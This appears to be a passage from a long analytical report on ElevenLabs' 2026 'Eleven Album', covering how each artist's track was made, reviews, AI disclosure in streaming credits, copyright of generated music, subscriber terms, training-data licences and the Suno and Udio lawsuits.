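Garfunkel doesn't sing on his track either. eWeek describes "Authorship" as a spoken-word piece with gentle piano and the sound of falling rain. The Daily Beast identifies the words as excerpts from his memoir, *What Is It All but Luminous*, and the piano as AI-generated. Garfunkel therefore wrote the text years before Eleven Music existed. The rain may not have come from the music model, since ElevenLabs didn't promote sound effects as a feature of the model until Music v2, four months later.

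The source of Garfunkel's voice is less clear. He could have read the passage again for the album, the recording could have come from his audiobook, or ElevenLabs could have generated it with a voice clone. His statement at the launch, "My voice plus the technology simply opens another door", is consistent with all three.

Art Garfunkel's own website suggests that his voice on the album is a clone. *The Eleven Album* (2026), posted there on the day of the release, describes the collection as "created entirely through artificial intelligence" and the final recordings as "computationally generated". Taken literally, that includes his voice, but also Minnelli's, which she says is real, so the post is a poor guide to any single track. It is signed "Team", doesn't quote Garfunkel, and mentions "Authorship" only in a caption. The site's legal notice puts its content under German copyright law,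 so someone in Germany may have written the post from press material, knowing little about the recording.

The audiobook is a plausible source for the reading on the track because Garfunkel narrated it himself. AudioFile's review, *What Is It All but Luminous* (2017), describes the recording as unabridged, so if the excerpts on the track appear in the published book, he had already recorded every word of them. However, Random House Audio released the audiobook and would probably have had to approve its reuse. That would have been awkward for a project that promised artists full ownership of their tracks, and recording a short passage again would have taken an afternoon at most.

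ElevenLabs could easily have cloned Garfunkel's voice. He had agreed to license it through the Iconic Marketplace two months earlier, and the company originally built its software to read text aloud. The soundalikes Billboard mentioned must also imitate someone. With Minnelli ruled out, Garfunkel and Feinstein are the obvious candidates, though a rapper such as IAMSU! might also count as a famous voice.

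Anyone with the 2017 audiobook could compare it with Garfunkel's track. No one reads a passage twice with exactly the same pauses and emphasis, so if the two match, the voice on the track came from the audiobook. If they don't, Garfunkel, who wrote the text, either read it again or had a clone read it, and only he or ElevenLabs can say which. It is not known whether he used a clone, but it is more likely here than on Minnelli's track, because she denied using one and he did not deny it in his statement or on his website.

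### Michael Feinstein and the final choice

Feinstein, who has spent his career preserving the songs of Gershwin and his contemporaries, made a dance track with Bobby Day, whom he calls his "music partner". ElevenLabs left Day off its list of contributors. He is not the Bobby Day who sang "Rockin' Robin", who died in 1990. In ElevenLabs' press release, Feinstein says the track sounds like "a traditional dance track" and that he and Day found it more exciting that way. He doesn't say whether he sings or plays on it, or what they asked the model to do.

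He defends this way of working by saying that people who see AI as a threat overlook what it can do with "art direction and guidance". AI may offer endless options, he says, but "creators have to make the final choices".

Choosing between drafts takes taste and judgement. If someone rejects 40 drafts and keeps the 41st, another person with the same drafts might have kept a much worse one. A good record producer can likewise improve an album a great deal by choosing between takes, but picking the best take of a guitar solo doesn't make the producer the guitarist. Feinstein and Day's choices are a reason to give them some of the credit for the track, but choosing a draft doesn't show that they composed it. How much they contributed depends on how detailed their instructions were, which they haven't disclosed.

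Feinstein also points out that George Gershwin was always interested in technology, and Garfunkel compares AI to microphones and multitrack recording. These comparisons don't address what bothers most critics, which is that Eleven Music supplies notes nobody played or wrote down. Gershwin's piano rolls let a mechanical piano reproduce his own playing, and a microphone captures a musician's performance. A drum machine is a closer comparison because it also replaced a player, and plenty of drummers disliked it for that reason, though somebody usually still had to program the beat.

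### Emily Falvey and KondZilla

Falvey wrote over a generated tropical house track, which she called a familiar process done in an entirely new way. Dance producers often send a songwriter a finished instrumental, and the songwriter adds the melody and lyrics. Falvey did the same with an instrumental generated by the model.

Falvey's track is a good example of AI assisting a songwriter, but if she would otherwise have worked with a producer, that person lost a fee and perhaps a share of the song. She presumably also sang it, since ElevenLabs describes her as a vocalist in electronic music, though neither she nor the company said so at the launch.

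KondZilla used the model to move between genres. The statement under that name describes experimenting with elements of Brazilian funk, a bass-heavy dance music from Rio de Janeiro, and translating "our aesthetics" into an English-language track that mixes trap and R&B. The song is "She got that fire", according to Mashable. The statement leaves out who wrote the lyrics and whether the vocals are human. The "I" in the statement may be the company's partner director, whom the album page labels "Tico", rather than the producer.

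KondZilla ends the statement by looking forward to making "a full Brazilian funk track with our identity" as the technology evolves. This suggests that the model wasn't yet good enough at the genre for which KondZilla is famous. ElevenLabs or KondZilla may instead have wanted a song in English for an international audience, but that wouldn't explain the need to wait for the technology. The full funk track did not appear on the second volume, to which KondZilla did not contribute.

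### Demitri Lerios's instrumental

Amante reviewed Lerios's piece, "Prelude Fury in C Mirror", in *ElevenLabs and the clone album* for the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. The review describes an instrumental with strings, wind instruments, a strong rhythm and a "mirrored", circular structure. Amante finds it closer to film music than to the classical works its title recalls.

Mashable says only that Lerios "co-created" the track with AI. He composes for film and television, so he could have written the piece himself and used Eleven Music only for the orchestral sound, or he could have described what he wanted and had the model generate it. The circular structure is possible either way, because a composition plan could put the sections in a mirrored order. But a plan doesn't control the individual notes, so if the melody itself runs backwards in the second half, Lerios more likely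 wrote it by hand.

### The remaining contributors

ElevenLabs published statements from only five of the thirteen contributors. It described the careers of the other eight, including Lerios, but not how they made their tracks.

Kai's "Uno, Dos, Tres" and Angelbaby's song are probably the tracks with the most AI in them. Both performers are fictional, so neither has a voice to record, although a real singer could have performed the part. These tracks could well be the fully generated songs that Billboard mentioned, but they can't explain the soundalikes of famous artists, because a character invented for AI music doesn't sound like anyone famous.

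King Willonius had the most experience making music with AI. For "BBL Drizzy", his 2024 parody song about the rapper Drake, he wrote the lyrics and used Udio, a rival music generator, to produce the music and vocals. He may well have used the same method for the album, writing the words and jokes and then picking the best version, but neither he nor ElevenLabs explained his process at the launch.

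Even less information is available about how IAMSU!, Patrick Patrikios and Sunsetto made their tracks. IAMSU! raps and produces, so he could have performed over a generated beat or produced a beat for a generated voice. Patrikios is a producer, so he probably had less need for a generated backing than Falvey did and may have used Eleven Music to generate the vocals instead.

At the launch, ElevenLabs described the style of Chris Lyons, whose firm is one of its investors, as "hip-hop energy with meditative frequencies". Its album page later listed "frequency music" along with Afrohouse and amapiano, two kinds of African dance music. Both describe Lyons as a producer and may not apply to his album track.

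### What critics thought of the music

Reviewers mostly disliked the album, though few discussed it song by song. Mashable's reviewer called "Uno, Dos, Tres" and "She got that fire" "painfully derivative" and considered this a common problem with AI-generated music. The reviewer admitted to generally finding AI music soulless and said the album had not changed that. The Verge described the album as a "mishmash" of genres and spoken word, and joked that an Eleven Album with 13 artists was a missed opportunity.

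Amante was kinder, and thought the piano on "Authorship" supported Garfunkel's narration without overpowering it. He judged Eleven Music's results "far above average", particularly next to tools that don't require a subscription. He also liked that people without money or musical training could make respectable songs. But he compared Minnelli's backing to the music in a clothes shop, and felt the process had removed some of the human element. He argued that a singer in an ordinary recording never performs a chorus the same way twice, and that AI loses this variation.

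That last argument is weaker than it looks, because human producers often copy one good chorus, paste it wherever the song needs it, and correct the singer's pitch. A generator can also produce choruses that differ from each other. If the voices of Minnelli and Falvey are real, their tracks still have whatever imperfections the singers left in.

Some of Amante's claims are also unreliable. He lists the rapper Denzel Curry among the artists, though Curry isn't on any of ElevenLabs' lists, and he says the tracks were climbing "the major global charts" without naming one. He presents the album's voices as synthetic but gives no evidence of how they were made, so his article doesn't help determine whether Garfunkel's voice is synthetic.

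Lerios's instrumental fared best. Mashable's reviewer thought it could pass for an ordinary film score, and Amante agreed that it would suit a film. But film music is often meant to stay in the background, where listeners are less likely to notice that a piece is generic than they would be with a song, which has to hold their attention on its own.

Mashable and Amante together judged only five tracks individually, those by Minnelli, Garfunkel, KondZilla, Kai and Lerios. Neither judged Falvey's, the clearest case of a songwriter writing a new song for the album. Their reviews therefore can't show whether the tracks with more human work are better.

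### AI disclosure in streaming credits

Listeners might look to Spotify's song credits to find out who or what made each part of a track. In September 2025, Spotify said it would support a new standard for disclosing AI use in credits, developed by DDEX, which sets data formats for the music industry. The standard lets artists indicate separately whether they used AI for the vocals, the instruments or the post-production (the work done after recording).

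Spotify's AI credits would suit the album. Minnelli could declare AI instruments and human vocals, and a similar entry for "Authorship" would show whether Garfunkel's voice was generated. But Spotify presented the system as voluntary and relies on artists to report their AI use through their labels or distributors, so a song without an AI credit may still have used AI. The artists also released their tracks through their own channels, so each could disclose different things. Mashable, The Verge and Amante do not mention any AI credits on the songs.

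Even a complete entry would not show whether "AI vocals" meant a clone of Garfunkel or an invented singer like Angelbaby, or whether "AI instruments" meant a backing track made from one prompt or one edited for weeks. Spotify has a separate rule for clones, which allows a track to imitate an artist's voice only if that artist has authorised it. Billboard's soundalikes would pass because the people they imitate had agreed. The rule protects the artist being imitated, but a listener may still not know that the voice is an imitation.

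Spotify said it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks, a category that includes duplicates and very short tracks uploaded to collect royalties as well as AI-generated songs. The Daily Beast, reporting the recent removals, described all of the tracks as AI-generated. Spotify did not ban AI music, and an artist who disclosed AI use on an album track would not have broken its rules.

### The tracks compared

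The table lists what the contributors, ElevenLabs and reviewers have said about each track. A dash means the launch announcements and reviews don't give a title.

| Contributor | Title | Human part | Generated part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liza Minnelli | "Kids, Wait Til You Hear This" | Spoken phrases, according to Minnelli | Dance arrangement | The Daily Beast |
| Art Garfunkel | "Authorship" | Text from his memoir; origin of the voice not disclosed | Piano; possibly the voice | The Daily Beast, Art Garfunkel |
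| Michael Feinstein, with Bobby Day | — | Direction and final choices; any singing or playing not disclosed | Not disclosed in detail | ElevenLabs |
| KondZilla | "She got that fire" | Ideas from Brazilian funk; lyricist and singer not disclosed | Not disclosed in detail | ElevenLabs, Mashable |
| Emily Falvey | — | Song written over the backing; singer not disclosed | Tropical house backing | ElevenLabs |
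| Demitri Lerios | "Prelude Fury in C Mirror" | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Amante, Mashable |
| Kai | "Uno, Dos, Tres" | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Mashable |
| Angelbaby | — | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | ElevenLabs |
| King Willonius | — | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | ElevenLabs |
| IAMSU! | — | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | ElevenLabs |
| Patrick Patrikios | — | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | ElevenLabs |
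| Sunsetto | — | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | ElevenLabs |
| Chris Lyons | — | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | ElevenLabs |

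## Who owns the tracks and who gets paid

According to ElevenLabs' press release, the album's artists keep full ownership of their work and receive all of its streaming revenue. They released the tracks through their own streaming channels, so Spotify's payments don't pass through ElevenLabs. These terms are generous for the record business, where labels usually keep most of what a recording earns.

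"All streaming revenue" can only mean what remains after Spotify and any distributor take their share. It may not cover plays on ElevenLabs' own website, which had Minnelli's song before the Spotify playlist did. If it doesn't, Minnelli earned nothing from those plays unless the company paid her separately.

ElevenLabs did not announce whether it paid the artists to take part, what promotion they owed it, or how long the agreements last. It also did not disclose whether it may train its models on the finished tracks or the voices in them. An artist can license a recording for training and still own it, so ownership alone doesn't show whether training is allowed. Minnelli said she would not let the company clone her voice, but the other four artists whose statements ElevenLabs published at the launch did not mention cloning or training.

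### What copyright protects in a generated song

ElevenLabs also promised the artists "full authorship", but a company can't really grant that. Copyright lets an author stop others from copying a song, and in the United States it protects only work by a human author. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) is the main official guidance on how that rule applies to AI.

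The Office concluded that people who use AI keep the copyright in whatever they created themselves, even if the finished work also contains generated material. Copyright covers the generated material only if a person had enough control over its expressive elements. In a song, these would include the notes and words, but not the general idea of a sad ballad. The Office judges this case by case, but it found that prompts alone did not provide enough control with the technology generally available at the time.

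Much of the reasoning comes from older disputes about commissioned work. In one, a charity ordered a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions. The courts accepted the sculptor as an author because he had sketched the design and carried it out. An appeals court found that the charity's directions were only ideas, which copyright does not protect. Universal Music made the same argument about music generators in a letter to the U.S. Copyright Office. It compared the user to someone who asks a friend for "a pretty love song in a major key" and later pretends to own part of it. The comparison works well for short prompts, though Universal was suing Udio at the time and had an interest in belittling what Udio's users did.

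It works less well for long and detailed instructions. Pamela Samuelson and two other law professors told the Office that a user should count as the author if her instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect her own conception of the work. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, doubted that users could often show this, because the results are so unpredictable. An Eleven Music composition plan falls between the two positions. It can fix the order, length and style of every section, but it leaves to the model the melody and harmony, which a composer would most want to protect.

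The courts have dealt with the easier question of whether a machine can be the author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture that he said his AI system had created on its own. He lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The justices could still consider human authorship in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

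Jason Allen's lawsuit is more relevant to musicians. He used more than 600 prompts to make a picture with the image generator Midjourney, and it won first place at the Colorado State Fair. The Copyright Office refused to register it, so he sued. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough* summarises his argument that Midjourney is a creative tool like a camera. In 1884 the Supreme Court allowed copyright in a photograph because the photographer posed the subject, chose the costume and arranged the scene. The difficulty for Allen is that someone writing a prompt, unlike a photographer, can't see the scene before making the picture.

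On 16 January 2026, five days before the album came out, the government asked the court to rule against Allen. His case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). Another law firm, McBrayer, expected a decision by the end of September. A win for Allen would help musicians who refine a song over dozens of drafts. Without such a ruling, they should assume that the number of prompts makes little difference to whether they can copyright the result.

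### How the law applies to the album

Minnelli has a good claim to the recording of her voice, so she could object if somebody copied the finished track. Her claim to the composition is much weaker. Copyright does not normally protect titles or short phrases, and she speaks "All eyes on you" rather than singing it, so it has no melody to protect. If her team only wrote prompts and chose between the results, anyone could put the same beat under their own vocals. Stem separation, which isolates the beat from her voice, would make that fairly easy. Her claim would be stronger if her consultants had edited or rearranged the music themselves, because the US Copyright Office accepts that human changes to AI-generated material can be protected.

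Garfunkel's text is much longer and comes from his memoir, so copyright protects the words no matter who or what reads them. If he recorded the reading himself, copyright also protects the recording of his voice. If a voice clone read it, he or his publisher could still stop people from copying the text, but his claim to the sound of the reading would be doubtful. In either case, others can probably use the generated piano without permission.

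Emily Falvey has the strongest copyright claim among the artists who explained their methods. She wrote a song over an AI-generated backing, so she should own the melody and lyrics, as well as the recorded vocal if she sang it. But she probably could not stop another songwriter from writing a different song over the same backing. The Copyright Office made a similar distinction in 2023, when it registered the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and the arrangement of its words and pictures, but not the individual images that Midjourney generated.

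A song generated entirely from prompts probably has no copyright in either the composition or the recording. If Angelbaby's track is one of these, a stranger could upload an identical copy and her makers would have no copyright claim against it, though they might persuade Spotify to remove it under its own rules. A songwriter who writes the lyrics, as King Willonius did for "BBL Drizzy", can own the words but probably not the tune the model generates for them.

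Feinstein's point that "creators have to make the final choices" does little to help him here. Arranging selected pieces into a new whole can be creative, so the European Writers' Council was too sweeping when it argued in its comments to the Office that choosing between several AI results is not a creative act. But someone who picks one complete draft hasn't arranged anything.

These limits also affect how the artists register their songs. The Copyright Office says applicants must limit their claims to their own contributions, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. American owners generally need a registration before they can sue for infringement, so an artist who claims a whole track may run into trouble when she tries to enforce the copyright. Other countries have their own rules, so the outcome may be different for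 KondZilla in Brazil or Sunsetto in Canada.

### What ordinary subscribers may do

ElevenLabs makes a similar promise to the public. "If you create music, you own that entirely," Sophia Noel of its partnerships team told NBC News. But ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (2026), which the company updated on 9 October, promise less. Users keep the rights in their songs "as between you and ElevenLabs", which means ElevenLabs will not claim a song for itself. The company doesn't promise that users can stop anyone else from copying the song, and it leaves them to check that the song doesn't infringe somebody's rights before they release it.

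The contract also restricts what users can do with the songs they "own". Under ElevenLabs' *Eleven Music v1 Terms* (2025), in force when the album came out, the cheapest plan that allowed streaming was Creator. Its subscribers could put songs on Spotify, but they could not use them in podcasts, advertisements, films or games, press them on vinyl, or play them in public. They also had to credit ElevenLabs wherever they published a song, in text at least as prominent as the words around it.

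ElevenLabs has since relaxed many of these rules but cut the amount of music Creator subscribers can generate by three quarters:

| | Album artists, as announced | Creator plan, November 2025 | Creator plan, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming services | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Online advertising | Yes, if they have full commercial rights | No | Yes |
| CDs and vinyl | Yes, if they have full commercial rights | No | Yes |
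| Film and television | Yes, if they have full commercial rights | No | No |
| Credit to ElevenLabs | Not announced | Required | Not required |
| Music generated per month | Not announced | 250 minutes | 62 minutes |

The album's headline terms were less unusual than they sounded. Any Creator subscriber could already release a generated song through their own streaming account, and ElevenLabs' published music terms did not give the company a share of the income. The artists' main advantage was probably their wider commercial rights. Lerios, for instance, composes for film and television, and none of the plans ElevenLabs sold online allowed tracks to be used there.

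When ElevenLabs launched Eleven Music on 5 August 2025, it barred subscribers on the Free, Starter and Enterprise plans from uploading songs to streaming services. Nine days later it lifted the ban for Starter, the cheapest paid plan (ElevenLabs, 2025), but it brought the ban back in November. Free and Starter users still cannot release their songs on streaming services, but if they upgrade to a plan that allows it, the new terms also cover songs already in their account. Someone can therefore write a song on the free plan and pay only when it is good enough to release.

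The restrictions bind the subscriber, who agreed to them, but not a stranger who finds the song on Spotify. If the song is fully generated and so has no copyright, the stranger could in principle use it in a film, even though the subscriber who made it could not. Hypebot's *Why AI Song Generators Don’t Grant Copyright* (2026) attributes users' lack of authorship to how companies design these products. That seems right, since users would own much more of a song if the tool let them write the melody.

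### What the tracks might earn

Streaming income is probably small for most of the artists. Spotify divides a pool of money according to each track's share of listening, rather than paying a fixed price per play. At an illustrative rate of $4 per thousand streams for the recording and composition together, which is not a rate Spotify publishes, a track would earn $400 from 100,000 streams, $4,000 from a million and $40,000 from ten million.

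Angelbaby has 400,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, which gives a rough idea of the audience her track might reach. If each of them played it once, it would earn about $1,600. If all 13 tracks reached a million streams each, they would earn $52,000 in total, before distributors' fees.

ElevenLabs gave up very little by leaving this money to the artists. Investors valued the company at $11 billion two weeks after the release. If the publicity raised its value by 0.001%, the gain would be $110,000, about twice the income from 13 million streams.

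ElevenLabs also got publicity that ordinary advertising could not easily provide, because a famous singer saying that the company respects artists is more persuasive than the company saying so itself. eWeek described the album as a public demonstration of "artist-approved" AI music while the industry was fighting over lawsuits and unauthorised songs.

### Bateman's objection

Justine Bateman, the filmmaker who told Mashable to ask how much the artists were paid, believes AI companies pay well-known artists "as marketing", to look legitimate to people who are not filmmakers or musicians and may not know what the professionals object to. She said nobody "legitimate in the business" works with these companies for free.

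Bateman was talking about AI partnerships in general and offered no evidence that ElevenLabs had paid anyone on the album, but the sums above give her argument some support. A few thousand dollars from Spotify would hardly persuade a star of Minnelli's standing to lend her name to a controversial technology, so she probably had another reason. It could have been a fee, publicity for her memoir or a belief in the project. Other artists may have hoped for income from licensing their voices. Chris Lyons needed no fee, because his firm already owned part of ElevenLabs and would gain if the company did.

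The company and the artists answered a different criticism. ElevenLabs described the terms as a commitment to "creator control, consent, and fair compensation". Minnelli praised the project for respecting the artist's ownership, and Garfunkel said he was impressed by its "respect for musicianship". These could all be accurate descriptions of a project whose endorsements were paid for. Paying musicians to work is fine, and using their names without paying them would be worse. But ElevenLabs should say whether it paid a fee so that listeners can take that into account when they hear the praise.

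### Arrangers and session players

The artists' share is generous partly because they have fewer collaborators to share with. A songwriter who works with a producer usually gives up a share of the song in return for the backing. If the model supplied all of Falvey's backing, she had no producer to share with.

At the rate ElevenLabs charged developers in May 2026, generating a three-minute draft of a track cost $0.45. No arranger or session player can match that price, and a singer who dislikes the first draft can ask for another without paying for more studio time.

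Less famous musicians have the most to lose. Soon after "BBL Drizzy" became a hit, music lawyer Gary Greenstein predicted in Fortune (2024) that people who make beats on the side would see "that source of income drying up". The article also included a prediction that famous producers would survive because artists want their names on a song, while "bedroom producers" who sell beats in bulk might disappear. Session players probably face the same risk, since most listeners never learn their names and they can't sell a track by name alone, as Minnelli can even if she only speaks on it.

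Othello Beats, a producer who has worked with the rappers Pop Smoke and Meek Mill, told Fortune that musicians do copy and rework old songs, but that a computer can do it on a much greater scale. A producer who imitates a funk record still has to spend a day making each new track, and can only take so much work from other people.

The album can't have taken work from many people. Minnelli hadn't made a studio album since 2010, and some of these tracks might never have existed without a cheap way to produce them. Film composers like Lerios already often use sampled instruments instead of an orchestra. Session players would lose work if singers who now hire a band began using AI instead. The money ElevenLabs pays to license training music would not necessarily make up for that, because it may never reach session players who own no share of the recordings.

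## Where the model's training music came from

Eleven Music could produce a dance beat for Liza Minnelli only because it had learned from other people's recordings. Developers of music models copy recordings, often whole, into a dataset, and the model learns patterns from them. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* explains that this copying is the legal problem, because copyright lets owners decide who may reproduce their work. Some AI companies asked the owners first, while others copied without asking and argue that this was fair use, an exception in US law for certain unlicensed copying. A company that wants permission generally needs it for both the composition and the recording of each song.

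Sophia Noel of ElevenLabs' partnerships team told NBC News that the model was "fully trained on licensed music" and that the company "didn't steal or take any music" to create it. The filmmaker Justine Bateman, however, accuses AI companies of building their systems on stolen work. Tift Merritt, a singer-songwriter who helped organise a campaign called "Stealing Isn't Innovation", says the AI music economy uses musicians' property "without transparency, consent, or payment", according to WBUR (2026).

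Neither charge is evidence about ElevenLabs in particular. Merritt's campaign also urges AI companies to sign licensing deals, which ElevenLabs says it did.

### How outsiders could check

ElevenLabs could answer most questions about where its training music came from by listing the catalogues used for each version of its model and letting an auditor compare the list with the dataset. It has not published such a list, but two laws might lead it to disclose something about the training data.

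The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Eleven Music launched three days after that cutoff, so the extension does not apply to it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules.

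However, the duty may not apply to Eleven Music. Under the Commission's rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets these criteria still doesn't count as general-purpose if its tasks are too narrow. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, mentions a song generator and speech transcription among the Commission's examples of narrow models. ElevenLabs does not appear to have published a summary for Eleven Music.

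Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of certain generative AI systems to describe their training data on their websites, according to Weil's *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025). ElevenLabs does not seem to have posted a description for its music model. Suno, a rival music generator, has posted one, but such descriptions can reveal little. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure* lists its users' content and "certain other licensed content" without naming whose music the company licensed.

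In October 2026, Suno admitted in a court filing that it had built its models with millions of recordings and had used a program to download training audio from YouTube, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). No court has made ElevenLabs disclose which recordings it used to train its music model or where it got them.

### The four licences

ElevenLabs has announced or confirmed agreements with four main music suppliers. Kobalt's terms are the best documented, because Billboard and Music Business Worldwide both obtained messages the publisher sent to its clients.

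| | Music covered | Who opts in | Payment | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin, August 2025 | Recordings from independent labels and distributors | Merlin's members | Similar to Kobalt's, according to Billboard's source | Similar to Kobalt's, according to the same source |
| Kobalt, August 2025 | Compositions | Kobalt's songwriters | A share of a royalty pool, based on the number and popularity of their songs | No identifiable soundalikes; watermarks; an outside company's filter for copyrighted material |
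| SourceAudio, 2025 | Millions of pre-cleared songs, including production music | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Believe, April 2026 | Music from a distributor for independent artists and labels; exact catalogue not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

Kobalt's songwriters share the pool according to how many of their songs ElevenLabs used for training. Kobalt then adjusts the shares with "digital proxies", which measure how popular the songs are on other platforms. Neither the size of the pool nor the exact proxies are public, so this example uses made-up numbers. If the pool held $1 million and the dataset had 50,000 songs, a songwriter with 25 of them would get $500, or about $1,000 if her songs counted double for popularity.

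Few songs qualified at first. Kobalt had to control all of the mechanical rights, which cover copying a composition, and a Merlin member had to clear the recording. Songs with a co-writer at another publisher therefore did not qualify, nor did anything a major label had recorded. Dataconomy (2025) named Adele and Nirvana among the artists on Merlin's website, and Beck and Bon Iver among Kobalt's, but this does not mean that any of them opted in. Merlin's members are labels and distributors, so an artist's say over her recordings may depend on her contract with them.

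Kobalt's agreement is worldwide and lasts two years, until about August 2027. The published terms don't cover what happens to the model after that. A company can take a song off a streaming service when a licence ends, but it can't easily remove the song's influence from a model it has already trained.

Kobalt's email to its songwriters said the music was for "a scalable, AI-driven production music library" for brands, studios and social media, which would not replace the traditional uses of their songs. Five months later, ElevenLabs was promoting an album by stars. The authorised soundalikes on that album also seem to conflict with the ban on identifiable soundalikes. ElevenLabs may have made those voices with its separate voice software, or the ban may cover only unauthorised imitations.

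The SourceAudio platform licenses music for film, television and advertising. Much of its catalogue is production music, which composers write for these uses and libraries license in bulk. "Pre-cleared" means the rights holders had already given permission, but the rights holder may be a library that bought the music outright years ago. ElevenLabs could therefore have a valid licence for a piece whose composer never agreed to AI training. ElevenLabs also signed a deal with Landr, a music production and distribution platform, on undisclosed terms.

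Believe confirmed its agreement on 30 April 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks*. Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, said AI platforms need to "compensate artists fairly for training", but the company did not disclose what ElevenLabs pays. The deal came three months after the album, so it is very unlikely to have supplied any of the music used to train the album's model.

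### How Kobalt would split $100

The most unusual part of Kobalt's deal is the share that goes to songwriters and their publishers. Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt’s AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing ‘parity’* reports a roughly equal split between compositions and recordings. In streaming, about three quarters of the royalties go to the recording:

| From $100 in royalties | Composition | Recording |
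|---|---|---|
| Typical streaming service | $25 | $75 |
| Eleven Music, under Kobalt's deal | $50 | $50 |

American publishers blame their small streaming share partly on section 115 of the US Copyright Act, which they say keeps them from negotiating freely. Section 115 does not restrict them in negotiations over AI training. Kobalt's request for an even split also had precedent, since such splits are common when a film or advertisement uses a song.

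The change looks like a clear gain for songwriters, but a singer who records other people's songs gets a smaller share than she would from streaming. Minnelli, who made her name with songs by Kander and Ebb, would lose out. The size of the pool also matters more than the percentages.

Kobalt protected its half with a most favoured nation clause, under which its terms automatically improve to match any better deal a record company negotiates with ElevenLabs. If a label insisted on the $75 it would get from streaming, Kobalt could claim $75 as well, and ElevenLabs would owe $150 instead of the planned $100. The clause gives ElevenLabs a strong reason to refuse the label, and Music Business Worldwide notes that it could put off large record companies that expect more than publishers get.

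### The album and Eleven Music Pro

ElevenLabs probably did not train the album's model on music by Merlin's and Kobalt's artists, although it had deals with both companies. When it launched Eleven Music in August 2025, it said a "range of partners" had helped to develop the first model. It announced Merlin and Kobalt separately, as partners for "a subsequent model" called Eleven Music Pro, which it planned to release in the coming months. Music Business Worldwide understood at the time that the basic version had been trained on production music, and Billboard's source also linked the Merlin and Kobalt catalogues to Pro.

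Chief executive Mati Staniszewski blurred the distinction on launch day when he told Bloomberg that ElevenLabs was working with Merlin, Kobalt, SourceAudio and other partners, some of them unnamed, "to bring the current product to the market". The company's written announcement is more precise and matches what both trade publications were told.

The dates suggest that the artists used the first version of Eleven Music, whose training music most likely came from SourceAudio and similar suppliers. ElevenLabs could have retrained the model before January, but there is no evidence that it did.

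This doesn't contradict Noel's claim, since production music can be fully licensed too, but it makes the claim less impressive. ElevenLabs presented the album as a model of artists' consent, yet the generator was probably trained on the work of library composers who may not have had a choice. Training on production music might also help explain why Mashable's reviewer found Minnelli's backing so generic, since composers often write such music to go unnoticed behind a voiceover.

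ElevenLabs seems never to have released a product called Eleven Music Pro. The name does not appear in its May 2026 announcement of Music v2 or in the list of music products in its September announcement of a deal with Universal. Pro may have become Music v2. ElevenLabs says it trained v2 only on licensed data and built it with "artists, labels, and publishers", but it has not disclosed whether the Merlin and Kobalt catalogues were part of that data.

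Kobalt pays the songwriters who opted in for songs used in training, so they may have earned nothing from the royalty pool if ElevenLabs dropped Pro and left their songs out of v2. More than half of the two-year term has passed.

### Suno and Udio

The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio in June 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. Some of those cases have ended in licensing deals.

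Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. The companies agreed to launch a subscription service trained on licensed music, and Universal said the settlement and new licences would compensate its artists, according to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025). Artists can choose whether to take part. Radio X reported that Udio also stopped users from exporting their songs, an arrangement the industry calls a "walled garden". The Eleven Album could not have been released on Spotify if it had been made under that restriction. Warner also settled with Udio, but Sony did not. After the court refused to let Sony expand its first suit, it filed a second in New York over thousands more recordings, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*.

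Suno signed a licensing deal with Warner in late 2025. In September 2026 it launched a new generation of models, v6, and said it would retire the old ones. It trained v6 on licensed Warner music and its users' data, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), and is adding music from BMG and Believe. In April, Believe was blocking songs made with Suno and calling the company a "pirate studio", but by September Believe had become a partner and was promising its artists an opt-in (Believe, 2026).

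Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, in one case over 560 recordings and in another, filed in September, over 60,202 more. Campbell (2026) reported in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that the labels argue Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. Suno told Axios that v6 uses technical lessons and user preferences from its older models, which may be part of what the labels object to. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work a company wilfully infringes, so the second suit could in theory cost Suno about $9 billion, well above the $5.4 billion at which investors valued it in June.

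Suno admits the copying but says it was fair use. It has asked the court to pause the second case until the judge rules on fair use in the first. The two sides have until 22 June 2027 to file motions that could decide the question, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of that year. The judge may also have to decide whether Suno broke a separate law by getting around YouTube's protection against downloads.

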